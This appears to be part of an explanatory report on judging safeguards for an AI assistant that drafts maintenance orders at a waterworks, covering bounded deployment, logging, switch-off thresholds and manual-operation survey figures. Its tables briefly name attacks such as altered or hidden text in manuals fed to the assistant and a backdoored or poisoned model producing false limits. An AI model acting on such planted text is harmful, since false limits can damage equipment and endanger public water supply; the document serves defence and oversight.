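Thapa and colleagues argue that security researchers and infrastructure operators work under different assumptions. Researchers usually assume repeatable offline experiments, clear system boundaries, available data and attackers with limited abilities. Operators run plants continuously, have few chances to test, and may depend on old equipment and on models that the vendor won't let them inspect. They may therefore be unable to use a defence that needs full access to the model or frequent retraining, even if it works well in a research paper.

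Four gaps can keep research from becoming practice. Principles such as "human oversight" often lack procedures, such as who may switch off the assistant at night. Many protective tools are still prototypes, or come from office IT and don't work with older control equipment. Experiments tend to leave out conditions that determine whether a safeguard is usable, such as short maintenance windows and a low tolerance for false alarms. Overlapping frameworks can leave it unclear whether the vendor or the operator should approve an update.

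Thapa and colleagues use these conditions to derive five criteria for judging whether a safeguard is fit for use. The last column of the table shows how each criterion applies to the maintenance assistant.

| Criterion | What it asks | Possible evidence at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | How long does it take to get from an unsafe output to confirmed containment? | A timed drill in which staff find and withdraw every copy of a false order |
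| Explainability and interpretability | Do explanations help staff decide whether to trust, override or stop using the AI? | Drafts that show the source page, its date and any conflict with the table of limits |
| Adversarial robustness | Does the system stay safe when an attacker combines several methods? | A test with an altered manual and a phone call that backs it up |
| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Can the operator verify components, control updates and undo them? | A rehearsal in which staff restore the previous model and document store |
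| Incident response | Can staff contain a failure, keep the evidence and continue the service? | A written plan that covers prompts, retrieved passages and permissions |

The latency criterion suits an assessment that starts from consequences, because the worst outcome determines how much time there is to catch an error. A false greasing interval takes months to wear out the pumps, so a monthly check of completed orders may be fast enough. A false temperature limit could ruin a bearing on the first hot day, so the trip switch has to protect against it. If an agent changes the pump's speed, staff might have only minutes to respond.

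Thapa and colleagues derived the criteria from published literature rather than trials at plants. They don't set a pass mark for any criterion, and they caution that the criteria are not a complete compliance framework. The criteria are most useful as a list of things that a test of the model alone would miss. For example, running 300 attacks on a copy of the store doesn't measure how long it takes to recall a printed work order.

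### How much authority to allow

On this evidence, the waterworks could reasonably let the assistant draft orders for pumps, motors and valves. The assistant would take limits and intervals only from the engineer's table, and a planner would approve every order. Dosing equipment and protective settings would stay outside its scope.

Thapa and colleagues call this arrangement "bounded deployment", which means restricting an AI system's authority, connections and potential for harm. They recommend it as the default for actions that are high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible. A good record in drafting wouldn't justify letting the assistant act. If the waterworks later wants an agent to adjust the pump's speed, staff should repeat the whole assessment, because the worst result and the time available would both change.

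### Telling manipulation from error

When someone eventually finds a false limit in an order, investigators will need to trace where it came from. Besides the stored question, passages and answer, they will need the standing instructions, the model's version and settings, a cryptographic fingerprint of each source file, and the name of the person who approved the order. CISA recommends recording an AI system's decisions under an identity distinct from those of users and other machines, so that investigators can separate what the assistant did from what the planner did.

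With this record, staff can look for the false value in the retrieved passages and run the same input again.

| What staff find | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No passage contains the value, and it appears in only a few reruns | The model invented it | Correct the order and look for similar errors |
| No passage contains it, but it appears in nearly every rerun for one part number | A backdoor or faulty training data | Stop using that version and tell the vendor |
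| The extracted text contains it, but the visible page doesn't | Hidden text, or a scanning error in the file's invisible text layer | Isolate the file and check others from the same source |
| The visible page contains it, but the manufacturer's copy doesn't | An altered file or an outdated edition | Compare fingerprints and dates, and warn other users |
| The manufacturer's copy also contains it | A mistake or an attack at the manufacturer | Ask the manufacturer's engineers |

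These findings only point to a likely cause. For example, a model without a backdoor might still produce the same false number every time. Reruns also require the exact model version that produced the error. A cloud vendor may already have replaced that version, so the contract should require the vendor to keep old versions available.

The waterworks should also keep its logs for longer than the EU AI Act's six-month minimum, because a pump greased once a year instead of every three months might not fail until later. Keeping them for two years would be safer, with access limited to a few people.

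### Switching the assistant off

CISA advises operators to set thresholds for going back to a system without AI. The waterworks might switch the assistant off after one confirmed case of planted text, or after two unexplained false limits in a month. The shift supervisor should be able to switch it off without calling the vendor or waiting for a manager.

Staff would first block the assistant's account and save a copy of the document store and the logs, because deleting the suspicious file straight away could destroy evidence. They would then search for every order that drew on the file, hold those that technicians haven't started, and inspect the machines where the work is already done. Other utilities may have the same data sheet, so staff would also need to tell the supplier and the national cybersecurity agency.

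If this assistant fails, staff can fall back on the original manuals and the table of limits, kept on paper or on a computer that doesn't run the assistant's software. The waterworks can test this fallback by working without the assistant for a week each year and counting the orders that go out late or wrong.

### The 15% figure for manual operation

An agent that runs equipment needs a much more demanding fallback. Only 15% of respondents to the *State of ICS/OT Security Survey* could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. SANS (2026), a company that sells security training, published the survey a week before the OT Cyber Coalition repeated the figure in an industry report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, on 17 November 2026. The IT Nerd took the figure from that report.

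*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Of these, 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, 40% did not know, and the remaining 11% or so presumably said they could not. The survey therefore shows widespread uncertainty, and does not show that 85% of plants would stop.

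SANS also surveyed senior security executives, all of whom expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that the two groups answered different questions and that SANS doesn't say how many executives responded. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, and respondents gave their own estimates. The answers cover industry in general, so the rate for waterworks could be quite different.

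Only 29% of the organisations surveyed test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Jason Christopher, who wrote the survey report, concluded that an assumption does not count as a capability until it has been tested. Executives said that 58% of their exercises require plant managers and frontline operators, the people who would have to run the plant by hand. Of all respondents, 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay the response or put it at severe risk.

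A waterworks needs at least five people on 40-hour weeks to keep one person at the pump for all 168 hours of the week, not counting cover for holidays and illness. A utility with three operators could run the pump by hand for a weekend but not a month, so it should arrange help from a neighbouring utility before it lets an agent run the pump.
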